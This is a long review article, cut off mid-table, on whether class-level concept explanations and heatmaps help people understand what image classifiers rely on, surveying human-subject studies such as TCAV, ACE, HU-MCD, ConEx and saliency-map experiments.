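# Do class-level explanations help people understand what a neural network has learned?

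## What class-level explanations claim and how understanding is tested

An image classifier is a program that gives a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled photographs rather than from rules written by a programmer, so even the engineers who train a network often cannot tell which properties of a picture it uses. Researchers in interpretability, or explainable AI, build explanations of what networks use. Some explanations cover a single prediction, such as why the network labelled a particular photograph "fire engine". Class-level explanations describe what the network relies on for a whole class of pictures, such as stripes for "zebra".

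Only experiments with human participants can settle whether class-level explanations help people understand a network better, and such experiments are rare. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found only 128 (0.7 per cent) that included any kind of human study.

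### Heatmaps, concepts and a fire-engine classifier

A network processes a photograph in layers. The first layer works on the colour values of the pixels, and each later layer works on the output of the one before. The numbers a layer produces for a given photograph are the layer's activations. The last layer produces one number per class, the class score (or logit), and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

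A hypothetical classifier sorts vehicles into "fire engine" and "lorry". Nearly all the fire engines in its training photographs were red, and it learned to rely on the colour red and a visible ladder. It therefore labels some red lorries as fire engines and misses some yellow fire engines. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, found that red also mattered for the fire-engine class in widely used image networks.

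A per-example explanation accounts for one prediction on one input. For images, it is usually a heatmap, a picture marking the parts of the input that most affected the output. One way to make a heatmap is to calculate, for each pixel, how much the class score would change if that pixel changed slightly, and to paint the influential pixels brightly. On a photograph of a red fire engine, the invented classifier's heatmap might highlight the ladder and the painted side panels. A viewer could conclude that the colour of the panels matters, or their shape, or the lettering on them. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that such maps show where to look but not what in that region drives the decision. Each heatmap also covers only one picture, so, as Kim and colleagues point out, anyone who wants a conclusion about the class has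 to judge the pictures one at a time.

A class-level explanation describes what a model relies on across many inputs it assigns to one class. Many explanations of this sort are built from concepts, meaning properties people can recognise, such as red or stripes, that researchers match to a pattern in the network's activations. The method of Kim and colleagues, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), makes the match in steps. An analyst collects photographs of red things and a set of random photographs, runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer, so that each photograph becomes a point in a space of many dimensions. A simple classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the red points from the random ones. The direction at right angles to that boundary, towards the red side, is the concept vector *v*. For a fire-engine photograph *x*,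 with activations *f(x)* at that layer and class score *h*, the analyst computes

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

which is the rate at which the fire-engine score rises as the activations move a little way in the red direction. The TCAV score for red is the share of fire-engine photographs for which S(x) is above zero. A score of 0.9 means that a nudge towards red raises the class score in nine photographs out of ten.

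Any set of photographs yields a vector, even if that vector is meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs, and discard a concept whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. The score still measures only whether the nudge helps, not how much, so a concept that helped slightly on every photograph would get a perfect 1.

Other methods produce a list of concepts, each with a weight. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a list of 37 concepts for the class "bedroom", beginning with bed (+4.2), coffee table (−1.5) and sky (+1.3). The weights come from fitting a formula that reproduces the network's predictions from the concepts present in each picture. For the invented classifier, the list might include red (+2.1), ladder (+1.8) and trees (−0.2). Unlike the heatmap, this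 list explicitly identifies the colour.

### Three claims in one

Anyone who offers "red matters for fire engines" as an aid to understanding is committed to three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The explanation has to hold across inputs. If red raises the score only for engines photographed in daylight, then "red matters" is a poor description of the class. The explanation can also depend too much on the labelled pictures the analyst used to find the concepts (the probe dataset). Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same network twice with the same method, changing only the probe dataset. The top concepts for the class "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one dataset, and plaything and road with the other. The concept vectors also differed for 32 concepts, with an average cosine similarity between the two datasets below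 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

An explanation also has to be faithful, meaning that it matches what drives the model's output, whether or not anybody understands it. A weighted list can be unfaithful because its weights record correlation. If fire engines often stand in front of fire stations, "garage door" may get a high weight even though the network ignores garage doors. Faithfulness can be tested without participants, for example by repainting the engines grey in the photographs and seeing whether the score drops. Kim and colleagues ran a similar test. They trained networks on pictures with captions printed on them, then removed the captions and used the loss of accuracy to measure how much each network had depended on them. Their concept scores closely matched these measurements.

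An explanation must also help people understand the model better than they would without it. Faithfulness does not guarantee this. As Colin and colleagues observe, a printout of all the network's parameters would be entirely faithful but useless to a reader, while a simplified account may be easy to grasp but wrong. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), however, reports the view that a person's ability to predict a model from its explanations is a special case of faithfulness. The distinction is worth keeping for class-level explanations because researchers have measured faithfulness far more than understanding. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), existing metrics mostly assess explanations against the model's behaviour or across inputs, and seldom measure whether readers understood anything from them.

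Part of the reason to expect class-level explanations to help comes from psychology. Lombrozo (2006), in *The structure and function of explanations*, argued that explaining something places it under a general pattern, which helps people generalise to new cases. Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, tested this idea with two invented categories of robot. Body shape sorted six of the eight robots correctly, and a subtler difference, pointed or flat feet, sorted all eight. Of the 75 people asked to explain why each robot belonged to its category, 26 found the rule about feet, compared with 6 of the 75 asked to describe the robots, though the describers remembered the details of most robots better. These participants made up their own explanations, whereas the reader of a concept list receives one ready-made. Ready-made explanations may also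 help, since Lombrozo reports an experiment by the psychologist Bob Rehder in which people generalised readily from explanations he gave them. Explaining can also hinder learning. When a pattern had two exceptions in ten items, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, found that 52 per cent of those who explained never learned to sort every item, against 25 per cent of those who thought aloud. Similarly, someone who has read that "red matters" might expect the network to classify every red vehicle as a fire engine.

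### What each test measures

In the simulation test, people predict the model's output on new inputs and are scored against what the model did, not against the true label. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed this test as "forward simulation". Suppose the test for the invented classifier has twenty photographs: five fire engines it recognises, five it misses, five lorries it mistakes for fire engines and five lorries it gets right. Four of the recognised engines and four of the mistaken lorries are red, and no other vehicle is. The fifth recognised engine is yellow and the fifth mistaken lorry is white, and both carry a raised ladder. A participant who names each vehicle correctly scores 10 out of 20, which is chance. One who has learned only that red matters scores 18, and one who also knows about ladders scores 20.

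So a high score is good evidence of usable knowledge, but not of complete knowledge, since the participant who scored 18 has never heard of the ladder. A low score is harder to interpret. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats forward simulation, with caveats, as a test of both faithfulness and intelligibility, so we can't tell from a failure which was missing. The concept list may have been wrong about the model, accurate but confusing, or accurate and clear but hard to apply to a blurred photograph.

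Counterfactual simulation, also from Doshi-Velez and Kim, comes closer to testing whether people understand the reasons for a prediction. Participants see an input and an output and have to name a change to the input that would alter the prediction. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made the test easier to run by showing participants an edited input and asking them to predict the model's new output. For example, participants might be asked whether the label would change if this engine were repainted white and nothing else changed.

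In a bias-discovery test, people say which properties the model relies on, and the experimenter scores them against a known answer. If a model recognises fire engines by colour and ladder, for example, a participant offered colour, ladder, number of wheels and background gets full marks for choosing the first two. The result is easier to interpret than a simulation score because it concerns what people learned. However, researchers can usually know the correct answer only by controlling the training pictures, which may then be much simpler than real ones. The test also does not show whether a participant could use the knowledge on a new photograph. Some correct answers may be guesses, since everybody knows that fire engines are red and many people would choose colour before seeing any explanation.

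Recognition tests are less demanding. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the best match among five candidate concepts from the same class. They also judged whether each candidate was recognisable and described the recognisable ones in a word or two, so the researchers could measure how closely different people's descriptions agreed. For the fire-engine classifier, a participant could pass such a test by matching the red patches and writing "red paint", whether or not the classifier used red. People cannot apply a concept they cannot identify, so recognition is necessary for understanding a concept list, but it is not sufficient.

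Other tests ask participants to rate explanations or choose the one they prefer. Doshi-Velez and Kim include a forced choice between two explanations, which they describe as a quantified version of a basic plausibility check. A participant might give the fire-engine list 6 out of 7 and the heatmap 4, but the evidence suggests that these ratings may be unrelated to how well the participant understands the classifier. Hase and Bansal had students rate explanations of models that judged film reviews and predicted incomes, then compared the ratings with the students' success at counterfactual simulation. For the film reviews, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. They note that this does not prove there is no link, and with 32 students the estimates were bound to be imprecise. Explanations that combined several methods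 were among the best liked but brought no clear gain in accuracy.

Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, treat satisfaction, understanding and performance as separate things to measure. They warn that extra explanation may increase the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's overconfidence about how well they understand complex systems. They also found little research comparing class-level with per-example explanations. The one result they cite comes from a simulated medical diagnosis system, where explaining single decisions raised immediate satisfaction, while explaining the system as a whole affected people's final judgements of understanding. A simulation test might not confirm these judgements.

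### Comparison groups and prediction leakage

A score of 16 out of 20 on the fire-engine test means little by itself. People may do well without any explanation because they know about vehicles or guess well what a computer would get wrong, so a study needs a group that receives no explanation. The stricter comparison is the example baseline, in which people see only inputs and the model's predictions. A participant who notices, among a dozen photographs, two red lorries that the model labelled "fire engine" may work out the colour rule unaided. If that group averages 16 and the readers of the concept list average 18, the list has added two points, whereas a comparison with chance would suggest eight.

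The other danger is prediction leakage, where an explanation reveals the answer to a test question without conveying how the model works. For example, heatmap software might tint the map orange whenever the model's output is "fire engine" and blue whenever it is "lorry". A participant who saw the map could score 20 out of 20 without learning that colour or ladders matter to the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim's original proposal allowed this, because it showed participants the explanation and the test input together. Hase and Bansal note that LIME, a popular method, includes the predicted probability in its explanation.

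An explanation that leaks the answer is not necessarily a bad one. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) estimates that human-written explanations give away the answer about 85 per cent of the time on one set of language questions and 97 per cent on another. To correct for this, the paper checks whether each explanation alone is enough to predict the output, calculates the benefit separately for explanations that leak and those that do not, and averages the two figures.

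Experiments with people more often deal with leakage by design. Hase and Bansal kept the explained examples apart from the test items in their forward test. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, predicted its output on new inputs, went back to the same 16 examples with explanations added, and then predicted again. Right and wrong model outputs were equally common, so naming the true label could not succeed, and participants had to answer every item. Colin and colleagues objected that people might improve on the second round through practice alone, and that showing the true labels during study could bias them. They used separate groups, hid the explanations at test time and added a control group whose maps had nothing to do with the model, in case any coloured picture makes people pay more attention. (Their Utility score divides the accuracy of the group with explanations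 by that of the group without.)

Hiding explanations during the test makes participants rely on memory. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants had trouble remembering what they had learned, and Colin and colleagues let theirs look back at the study examples. A class-level explanation such as "red and ladders matter" is easier to remember than fifteen heatmaps, which participants must first summarize for themselves. Because the class-level explanation is the same for every photograph, it can also stay on screen without revealing any particular answer, as long as nobody adds up the weights for the participant.

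## Whether concepts recur across images and can be recognised

A class-level explanation such as "red matters for fire engines" has to hold for photographs the analyst never looked at. Readers also have to know what "red" refers to, which is less obvious when a program has picked out the concept. Researchers can check both requirements without asking anyone to predict what the model will do.

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) aim to measure recurrence directly. They count an explanation as general if it "captures the essence" of why a model behaves a certain way across samples, rather than explaining its output on a single image.

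### Erasing concepts from the activations

A TCAV score shows whether moving the activations slightly towards red would raise the class score. It doesn't show whether the prediction depends on red, or whether red alone is enough for it. Canizales and colleagues test this by removing concepts from the activations and running the rest of the network on what remains. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that keeps the prediction the same when every other concept in the vocabulary is erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction when all the other concepts stay in place. A set is minimal if no smaller set inside it has the same effect.

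Suppose the invented fire-engine classifier has concept vectors for red and ladder that lie at right angles and have length 1. A photograph with activations *z* = (0.6, 0.8) then has strength 0.6 on red and 0.8 on ladder. To erase a concept *c*, the analyst subtracts the part of *z* that points along it:

r = z − (c · z)c

Suppose a photograph has a red strength of 0.6 and a ladder strength of 0.8, and the network predicts "fire engine" whenever twice the red strength plus the ladder strength exceeds 0.5. Erasing a concept sets its strength to 0. The intact photograph scores 2.0. It scores 0.8 without red and 1.2 without ladder, so erasing either one doesn't change the prediction. Erasing both lowers the score to 0, and the network predicts "lorry" instead. The photograph therefore has two abductive explanations, {red} and {ladder}, and one contrastive explanation, {red, ladder}.

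Real concept vectors overlap, so subtracting "red" would also disturb "brick" or "rust". The erasure method that Canizales and colleagues propose therefore looks for the smallest change to *z* that sets the erased concepts to zero and leaves the others as they were:

r = z − CG⁺(Cᵀz − t)

Here the columns of *C* are the concept vectors, *G* is CᵀC, G⁺ is its generalised inverse, and *t* lists the strengths the analyst wants (zero for an erased concept, the current value for the rest). The researchers also tried two existing methods. SPLiCE rewrites the activations as a mixture of a few concepts and drops the unwanted ones. LEACE transforms the activations so that no linear classifier can detect the erased concept.

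The concept vectors came from CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in one shared space. For "taxi", the researchers fed CLIP dozens of captions such as "a photo of a taxi" and averaged the resulting vectors, so they didn't have to collect pictures of taxis. To study a different network, they fitted a linear map from its activations into CLIP's space and another back.

Strictly, the concepts in an abductive explanation should be enough to keep the prediction whichever other concepts are present, but with a vocabulary of 300 nobody can check every combination. Canizales and colleagues check only the case where all the other concepts are removed, and assume that putting one back never moves the prediction away from the original. They tested this assumption by adding up to ten random concepts, one at a time, to common explanations. The prediction held in 99 per cent of checks for one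 group of images but only 53 per cent for another, so some of the explanations don't meet the strict definition. The paper's contrastive explanations don't depend on the assumption.

### Measuring recurrence

Canizales and colleagues build class-level explanations by counting the explanations of individual images. They take a set of images on which the network does the same thing, such as cars it labels correctly or lakes it mistakes for pasture, and make a histogram of how many images share each explanation. Each explanation has a positive or negative sign. "Flight (−)" for a car means that the car's activations point away from "flight", which is useful to a network that also has to recognise planes and birds.

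To test whether the same explanations are common across different images, the set is split at random into two halves. The *K* most frequent explanations are taken from each half (with *K* up to five), and the two lists are compared by their intersection over union, which is the number of explanations that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one.

For the fire engines, one half might yield {red}, {ladder}, {siren}, {red, wheels} and {hose}, and the other {red}, {ladder}, {siren}, {red, road} and {not trees}. Three explanations appear in both lists and seven appear in at least one, so the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. The measure is strict, since two lists of five that share four explanations score only 4/6, or 0.67.

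The overlap score is even stricter with long explanations, because {red, wheels} and {red, road} count as entirely different although both contain red. Suppose each concept in an explanation has an 80 per cent chance of appearing again in the matching explanation from the other half, independently of the rest. About four in five one-concept explanations will recur, giving an overlap of about 0.67. A three-concept explanation recurs intact with probability 0.8³, or 0.51, so the overlap falls to about 0.34, and with six concepts it falls to about 0.15. The individual concepts are equally stable in all three cases, so a low score can mean either that the explanations change from sample to sample or just that they are long.

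Canizales and colleagues applied this to CLIP and two older classifiers, ResNet18 and VGG19, using two image datasets, RIVAL10 (animals and vehicles) and EuroSAT (satellite images of land). They conclude that the most frequent explanations stay stable in most cases, about equally for correct and mistaken predictions, but they show the overlaps only as bar charts, without the values. Some combinations of methods scored zero. The combination that did consistently well paired LEACE with a search that stops at two concepts, but the measure favours short explanations.

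They do report how many images each explanation covers. The table includes one behaviour for each network and collection, and shows the explanation that covers the most images under any erasure method.

| Network and pictures | Behaviour | Top abductive explanation | Top contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, RIVAL10 | cars, correct | not flight (88%) | wheel and not barrier (89%) |
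| ResNet18, EuroSAT | annual crops, correct | plate (99%) | brown (100%, tied with three others) |
| VGG19, RIVAL10 | cats, correct | milk (57%) | not agricultural (35%) |
| VGG19, EuroSAT | annual crops, correct | modest (96%) | beach (92%) |
| CLIP, RIVAL10 | frogs, correct | reptile (94%) | reptile (99%) |
| CLIP, EuroSAT | permanent crops labelled as highway | solar (83%) | solar and court (92%) |

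In the four behaviours examined most closely, five or fewer explanations covered every image under at least one erasure method. Explanations of one or two concepts usually covered more images than longer ones. The coverage percentages exclude images whose prediction stayed the same even when the whole vocabulary was erased, because those images have no explanation in that vocabulary. With CLIP and a 150-word vocabulary, this excluded up to a quarter of the RIVAL10 photographs.

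Concepts do recur across images, but "plate" for farmland and "modest" for the same farmland in another network are hard to take seriously as descriptions of what a classifier relies on. The vocabulary began as words from captions of everyday photographs, and a satellite image of a field has to match something on that list. Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similar dependence on the labelled pictures behind a concept list. The explanations also depend on the erasure method. For cars, the most common abductive explanations under the researchers' own method were "not flight" (88 per cent) and "taxi" (86 per cent), whereas under SPLiCE the most common one combined four concepts and covered only 17 per cent.

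Canizales and colleagues rightly argue that a high overlap is very unlikely to arise by chance, since there are thousands of possible explanations. But a quirk of the vocabulary could also produce it. Both halves pass through the same network with the same concept vectors, so a quirk that affects 99 per cent of images will top both lists.

To judge whether the concepts made sense, the researchers had Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro mark each word in an explanation as relevant or irrelevant to the behaviour. No people took part in any of the tests. More explanations came out plausible than implausible, but many mixed relevant and irrelevant words, such as "boat, sausage, wreck and sea" for ships. VGG19 did worst, and the researchers suspect the cause may be the mapping into CLIP's space rather than the network.

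### Recognising and naming concepts

Some methods start from pictures rather than from words people know, such as "sausage". They produce collections of image fragments, which then have to be tested to find out whether people see anything in common among them. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, an influential method of this sort, and set three criteria for its output. Examples of a concept should be meaningful on their own and mean similar things to different people. They should look like each other and unlike examples of other concepts. The concept should also be important, meaning that it is necessary for the network to predict the class correctly.

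ACE cuts 50 photographs of a class into pieces at three scales, to catch textures, parts and whole objects. It resizes each piece, runs it through the network, and groups together pieces with similar activations. It then throws out stray pieces and any group that comes from only a few photographs, so every group it keeps recurs to some extent. Each remaining group counts as a concept and gets a TCAV score. Applied to Inception-V3, a standard image classifier of the time, ACE ranked players' jerseys above the ball for "basketball". The researchers checked 50 training pictures for that class and found a jersey in 48.

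In the first human test, 30 participants saw six image pieces at a time and picked the odd one out. They were right 99 per cent of the time with ACE's concepts and 97 per cent with hand-labelled concepts, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. In another test, 30 participants saw four pieces from one concept and four random pieces from the same class, and chose the more meaningful set. They chose the concept 95.6 per cent of the time. They agreed much less when describing their choice in one word. On average, 56 per cent used the most popular word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

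That last example matters more than the 99 per cent because a network that responds to faces and one that responds to people will treat a photograph of someone's back differently. Participants who all passed the odd-one-out test would disagree about what to expect. They did not have to predict the network's output in these tests, but participants in a later simulation test in *CRAFT* did, using ACE's concepts.

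The odd-one-out test is also easy. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) gave ACE a harder test. Their own method, HU-MCD, cuts up photographs with the Segment Anything Model, which was trained on outlines that people had drawn or corrected, so its pieces tend to follow the edges of real objects. HU-MCD also avoids the resizing and grey filling that ACE needs, which can distort the network's response. It represents each concept as a small space of several directions in the activations, whereas TCAV uses a single vector. The contributions of all the concepts, plus a remainder, add up exactly to the class score. They also do in an earlier method, MCD, but it uses a coarse grid instead of cut-out objects.

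Grobrügge and colleagues gave 41 participants a matching task, which *ConEx* later repeated almost unchanged with 58 participants. Participants saw five candidate concepts, each shown as a group of example pieces, and could match the highlighted region to up to three groups or to none. Each study compared its own method with ACE and MCD. Both measured how similar the descriptions were by comparing word vectors, where a higher score indicates closer meanings.

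| Study and method | Regions matched correctly | Concepts called recognisable | Similarity of descriptions, same concept | Similarity of descriptions, different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grobrügge and colleagues: HU-MCD | 70% | 67% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Grobrügge and colleagues: ACE | 43% | 46% | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Grobrügge and colleagues: MCD | 31% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| *ConEx*: its own method | 72% | 70% | 0.52 | 0.28 |
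| *ConEx*: ACE | 58% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| *ConEx*: MCD | 34% | 62% | 0.47 | 0.39 |

ACE's score drops from 99 per cent to 43 or 58 per cent when people have to tell its concepts apart from others in the same class. This is the relevant comparison for a class-level explanation, since someone reading the list of concepts for "police van" has to distinguish the tyre from the asphalt underneath it. People can find concepts recognisable and still confuse them with one another. Participants in the 2025 study called half of MCD's concepts recognisable, yet matched fewer than a third of the regions correctly. Grobrügge and colleagues attribute this to MCD producing several near-identical concepts for a class. When they counted only concepts that a participant had given a unique description, the recognisable share fell to 38 per cent for MCD and 61 per cent for HU-MCD.

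HU-MCD and the *ConEx* method were never tested against each other, and the two-point difference between their scores is not meaningful, because ACE, the baseline in both studies, scored 43 per cent in one and 58 per cent in the other. The range of classes was also narrow. Grobrügge and colleagues used ten, and each participant in either study saw only five. Grobrügge and colleagues also excluded anyone who scored below 20 per cent, the rate for guessing a single group, which will have raised the averages somewhat.

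The *ConEx* result also needs careful reading because its concepts start out as ordinary English descriptions, which are naturally easy to recognise. The language model GPT-4o proposes phrases for a class, such as "yellow legs" for a green heron. A second program looks for each feature in the photographs, and the method keeps those it finds in at least 15 per cent of the class's images, provided they cover enough of the object. Participants also rated these concept sets 8.3 out of 10 for clarity and 8.5 for how well they fitted the class, but these ratings don't show that the classifier uses the concepts. A green heron has yellow legs whether or not the classifier uses them to identify it. *ConEx* provides some separate evidence of what the classifier uses by masking parts of images and measuring the change in the output.

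Setting the recurrence threshold above 15 per cent doesn't always improve the explanations. Raising both thresholds to 40 per cent left 1,022 of several thousand concepts and made the explanations less faithful, probably because some of the rarer concepts distinguished a class from its neighbours.

### Why a stable, nameable concept may not help

Wheels would do very well in all of these tests. They appear on every fire engine, they would rank near the top of the list in any two samples of photographs, and everybody would write "wheel". A network that also has to recognise buildings and boats may depend on them. But in the twenty-vehicle simulation test from the previous section, the lorries all have wheels too, so a participant who had learned only that "wheels matter" would score 10 out of 20. People can predict the output better when they know how the pictures that get the label differ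 from those that don't, and recurrence within a class doesn't measure that difference.

A concept can separate the classes and still leave much of the network's behaviour unexplained. If red is enough for the prediction in 90 per cent of fire-engine photographs, we still don't know what the network will do with a yellow fire engine. Other sets of concepts may also be enough. For lakes that VGG19 mistook for pasture, one of the searches by Canizales and colleagues found over 10,000 abductive explanations per image on average. A short list of the most common explanations is readable because it omits nearly all the others, and it also omits how the network weighs concepts that count for and against a prediction.

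Recognisable concepts can still help people form hypotheses about a network. Grobrügge and colleagues found a "human hands" concept among pictures of the tailed frog, and anyone who sees it can guess that the network might react to hands. But a person has to make predictions from the photograph, while the concept is defined in the network's activations, so what the person sees may not match what the network detects.

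Canizales and colleagues found that erasing "sea" and "freight" from the activations of some ship photographs changed the network's prediction. They then used an image generator to remove the sea and freight from the pictures, replacing the water with white space, dirt or grass, and did the same with other concepts for deer, cars and frogs. The network gave 96 per cent of the edited images the same label as before. The removed concepts were still present in the activations, apparently because the network infers them from the rest of the picture. Someone who understood the explanation that ships need "sea" and "freight", and so predicted that a ship in a field would lose its label, would almost always be wrong.

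## What heatmaps of single images teach about a class

People without a class-level explanation can try to work one out from heatmaps. Someone who sees the ladder highlighted in most of a dozen heatmaps of fire engines may conclude that ladders matter to the network. If people did this reliably, a concept list would save them time but add little to their understanding. Two experiments with image classifiers, published between 2017 and 2020, tested how well people do this. Later studies with other kinds of data help explain the results.

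### Picture or caption

Kim and colleagues tested heatmaps as a way of discovering bias, using their photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed at the bottom of each. They trained one network on photographs whose captions always matched the picture. For the other three, they replaced a set share of the captions, up to 100 per cent, with random words such as "rabbit". Each network could learn from the picture, the caption or both, and the researchers estimated which it had used from its accuracy on photographs without captions. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, even the one whose captions were always right.

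The human experiment covered two of these networks, one with fully reliable captions and one with fully random captions. Fifty workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each judged one network in six rounds (three classes, with two heatmap methods for each). In each round, they saw four photographs with their heatmaps, then rated on ten-point scales how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They also rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

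Workers shown the heatmaps chose the right answer 52 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent. With about 300 judgements, the margin of error is at least six percentage points either way, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is very unlikely.

People may have read the heatmaps sensibly, rather than guessed, and still averaged near 50 per cent because the two heatmap methods suggested different answers. Whenever one method conveyed the right answer, the other failed to. For cabs and the network with reliable captions, workers wrongly rated the caption as more important. Choosing a better method isn't straightforward either. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and Zhang (2025) compared methods by user ratings, user performance and mathematical metrics, and found that the best method depended on which kind of measure they used.

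The workers were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Confidence was more closely related to correctness in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tested explanations based on parts of birds. On a four-option scale, average confidence was 2.95 for correct answers and 2.32 for incorrect ones.

Kim and colleagues contrast the workers' performance with the paper's own concept scores, which correctly showed that the picture mattered more for cabs. However, none of the workers saw a concept score, and they might have misread those too. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people understand concept scores better than heatmaps. It also had no group that saw the photographs without heatmaps.

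### Predicting cats and horses

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran a simulation test on a more realistic network that recognized 20 kinds of object in everyday photographs. They chose a network with less than the best available accuracy to test whether people could learn its weaknesses as well as its strengths.

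The 64 participants, who all had a technical background, predicted whether the network would detect a cat (or, in half the cases, a horse) in 14 new photographs. Beside each one they saw 12 similar photographs from the training set, with the network's results. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and detected it in three where it wasn't present. Half the participants also saw a heatmap for each of the 12 examples. Separately, half saw a bar chart of the network's ten highest class scores. This made four groups, and the one that saw only examples and results is the example baseline. Nobody saw a heatmap of the test photograph, so the heatmaps couldn't reveal the answer.

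Participants who saw heatmaps predicted 60.7 per cent of the outputs correctly, against 55.1 per cent for those who didn't (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph out of 14. The class scores made no significant difference, and neither the heatmaps nor the scores changed people's confidence.

Both figures look worse given the mix of test photographs. The network reported the animal in ten of the fourteen, six times correctly and four times wrongly, so a participant who always answered "yes" would have scored 71 per cent. Participants tended to assume that the network would be right, predicting a correct output 67.3 per cent of the time, although it was correct on only 42.9 per cent of the photographs. Across all four groups, they anticipated 79.4 per cent of its correct detections, 46.9 per cent of its false alarms and 36.7 per cent of its misses.

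The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the share of errors participants anticipated, 49.2 per cent of false alarms and 43.8 per cent of misses, in a passage about participants with heatmaps. If these figures describe only that group, then people without heatmaps anticipated about 45 per cent of the false alarms and 30 per cent of the misses, and nearly all the benefit of the heatmaps came on photographs the network got wrong. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design doesn't support conclusions about each type of outcome, partly because the test included no photographs in which the network correctly reported no animal.

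Heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed two or three features that they thought the network responded to. The researchers separated features that a heatmap could highlight, such as ears, legs or a saddle, from general ones, such as background, colour or image quality. Features that a heatmap could highlight made up 83.9 per cent of those mentioned by people who saw heatmaps, and 54.6 per cent of those mentioned by people who didn't. For horses, the maps drew attention to legs, outline, tail and belly.

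Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that heatmaps helped people learn about some features the network is sensitive to. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody had independently established which features the network used, so the researchers couldn't tell whether participants' lists were right. The researchers note that if the network was sensitive to contrast or background, the heatmaps may have drawn people away from the right answer.

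### Where, not what

A heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. To learn about the class "horse" from a heatmap that highlights a horse's legs, people have to guess which property of the legs matters to the network, then apply that guess to other photographs. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe several reasons why this is hard. Legs look different from another angle or at another size. A heatmap doesn't show how far the "horse" score would fall if the legs were hidden, or whether they matter less when a saddle is visible. When the network misses a horse, the heatmap is usually almost blank, so the viewer can't see what was lacking. A heatmap also can't highlight brightness or contrast, because they are properties of the whole picture.

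Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested the first step almost in isolation. They invented a classifier that assigned a wavy line to class A if a peak had been added at one point and to class B if a dip had been added. The rest of the line had random peaks and dips of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to find the added one. The added peak or dip was placed at random, so the heatmap alone didn't reveal the class. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the classifier's output on 20 more, with heatmaps but no feedback.

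Of the 200 participants, 51 saw heatmaps that marked the right stretch of the line. On average they predicted 69 per cent of the lines correctly, against 50 for guessing, though some scored very high and others close to chance. Only 14 of the 51 could say afterwards that the classifier used local peaks and dips, while 31 named something else, such as the overall trend. Even among the 23 who predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly, only 12 described the rule correctly. Participants whose heatmaps overlapped the right stretch by only 70 per cent averaged 54 per cent. Inaccurate heatmaps can explain some failures, but many people also failed with accurate ones. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it doesn't show how much the accurate maps helped.

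The second step also depends on which pictures people see. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that explanations can look sensible for some inputs even when a model relies on a misleading feature, because not every input contains it. Suppose a network recognises horses partly by a photographer's watermark that appears on 10 per cent of horse photographs. Someone who looks at heatmaps of four random horse photographs has a 66 per cent chance of seeing no watermark, and with twelve the chance is still 28 per cent.

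Software can do some of this work. The same paper describes SpRAy, which sorts large numbers of heatmaps into clusters of similar maps, so the maps that highlight the watermark would probably form their own cluster. A person who knows the subject still has to recognise what the maps in a cluster have in common.

### Overestimating what one has learned

Generalising from explanations of single predictions is still difficult when the relevant feature is named. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied explanations of a model that predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan, in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* The explanations came from SHAP, a method that divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the input features. For one applicant, for example, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points from an average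 of 32 per cent. The features had names, so participants didn't have to guess what a highlighted region meant.

Forty people took part with a moderator present, and 107 took part online without one. They explored a table of 16 loan requests with explanations, and could draw new requests or try invented ones. They then described in writing how the model worked and answered eight questions about its predictions on other requests. Finally, the researchers showed them their results. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage, and the online group also rated it after seeing predictions without explanations.

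| Stage just completed | Average rating, moderated group | Average rating, online group |
|---|---|---|
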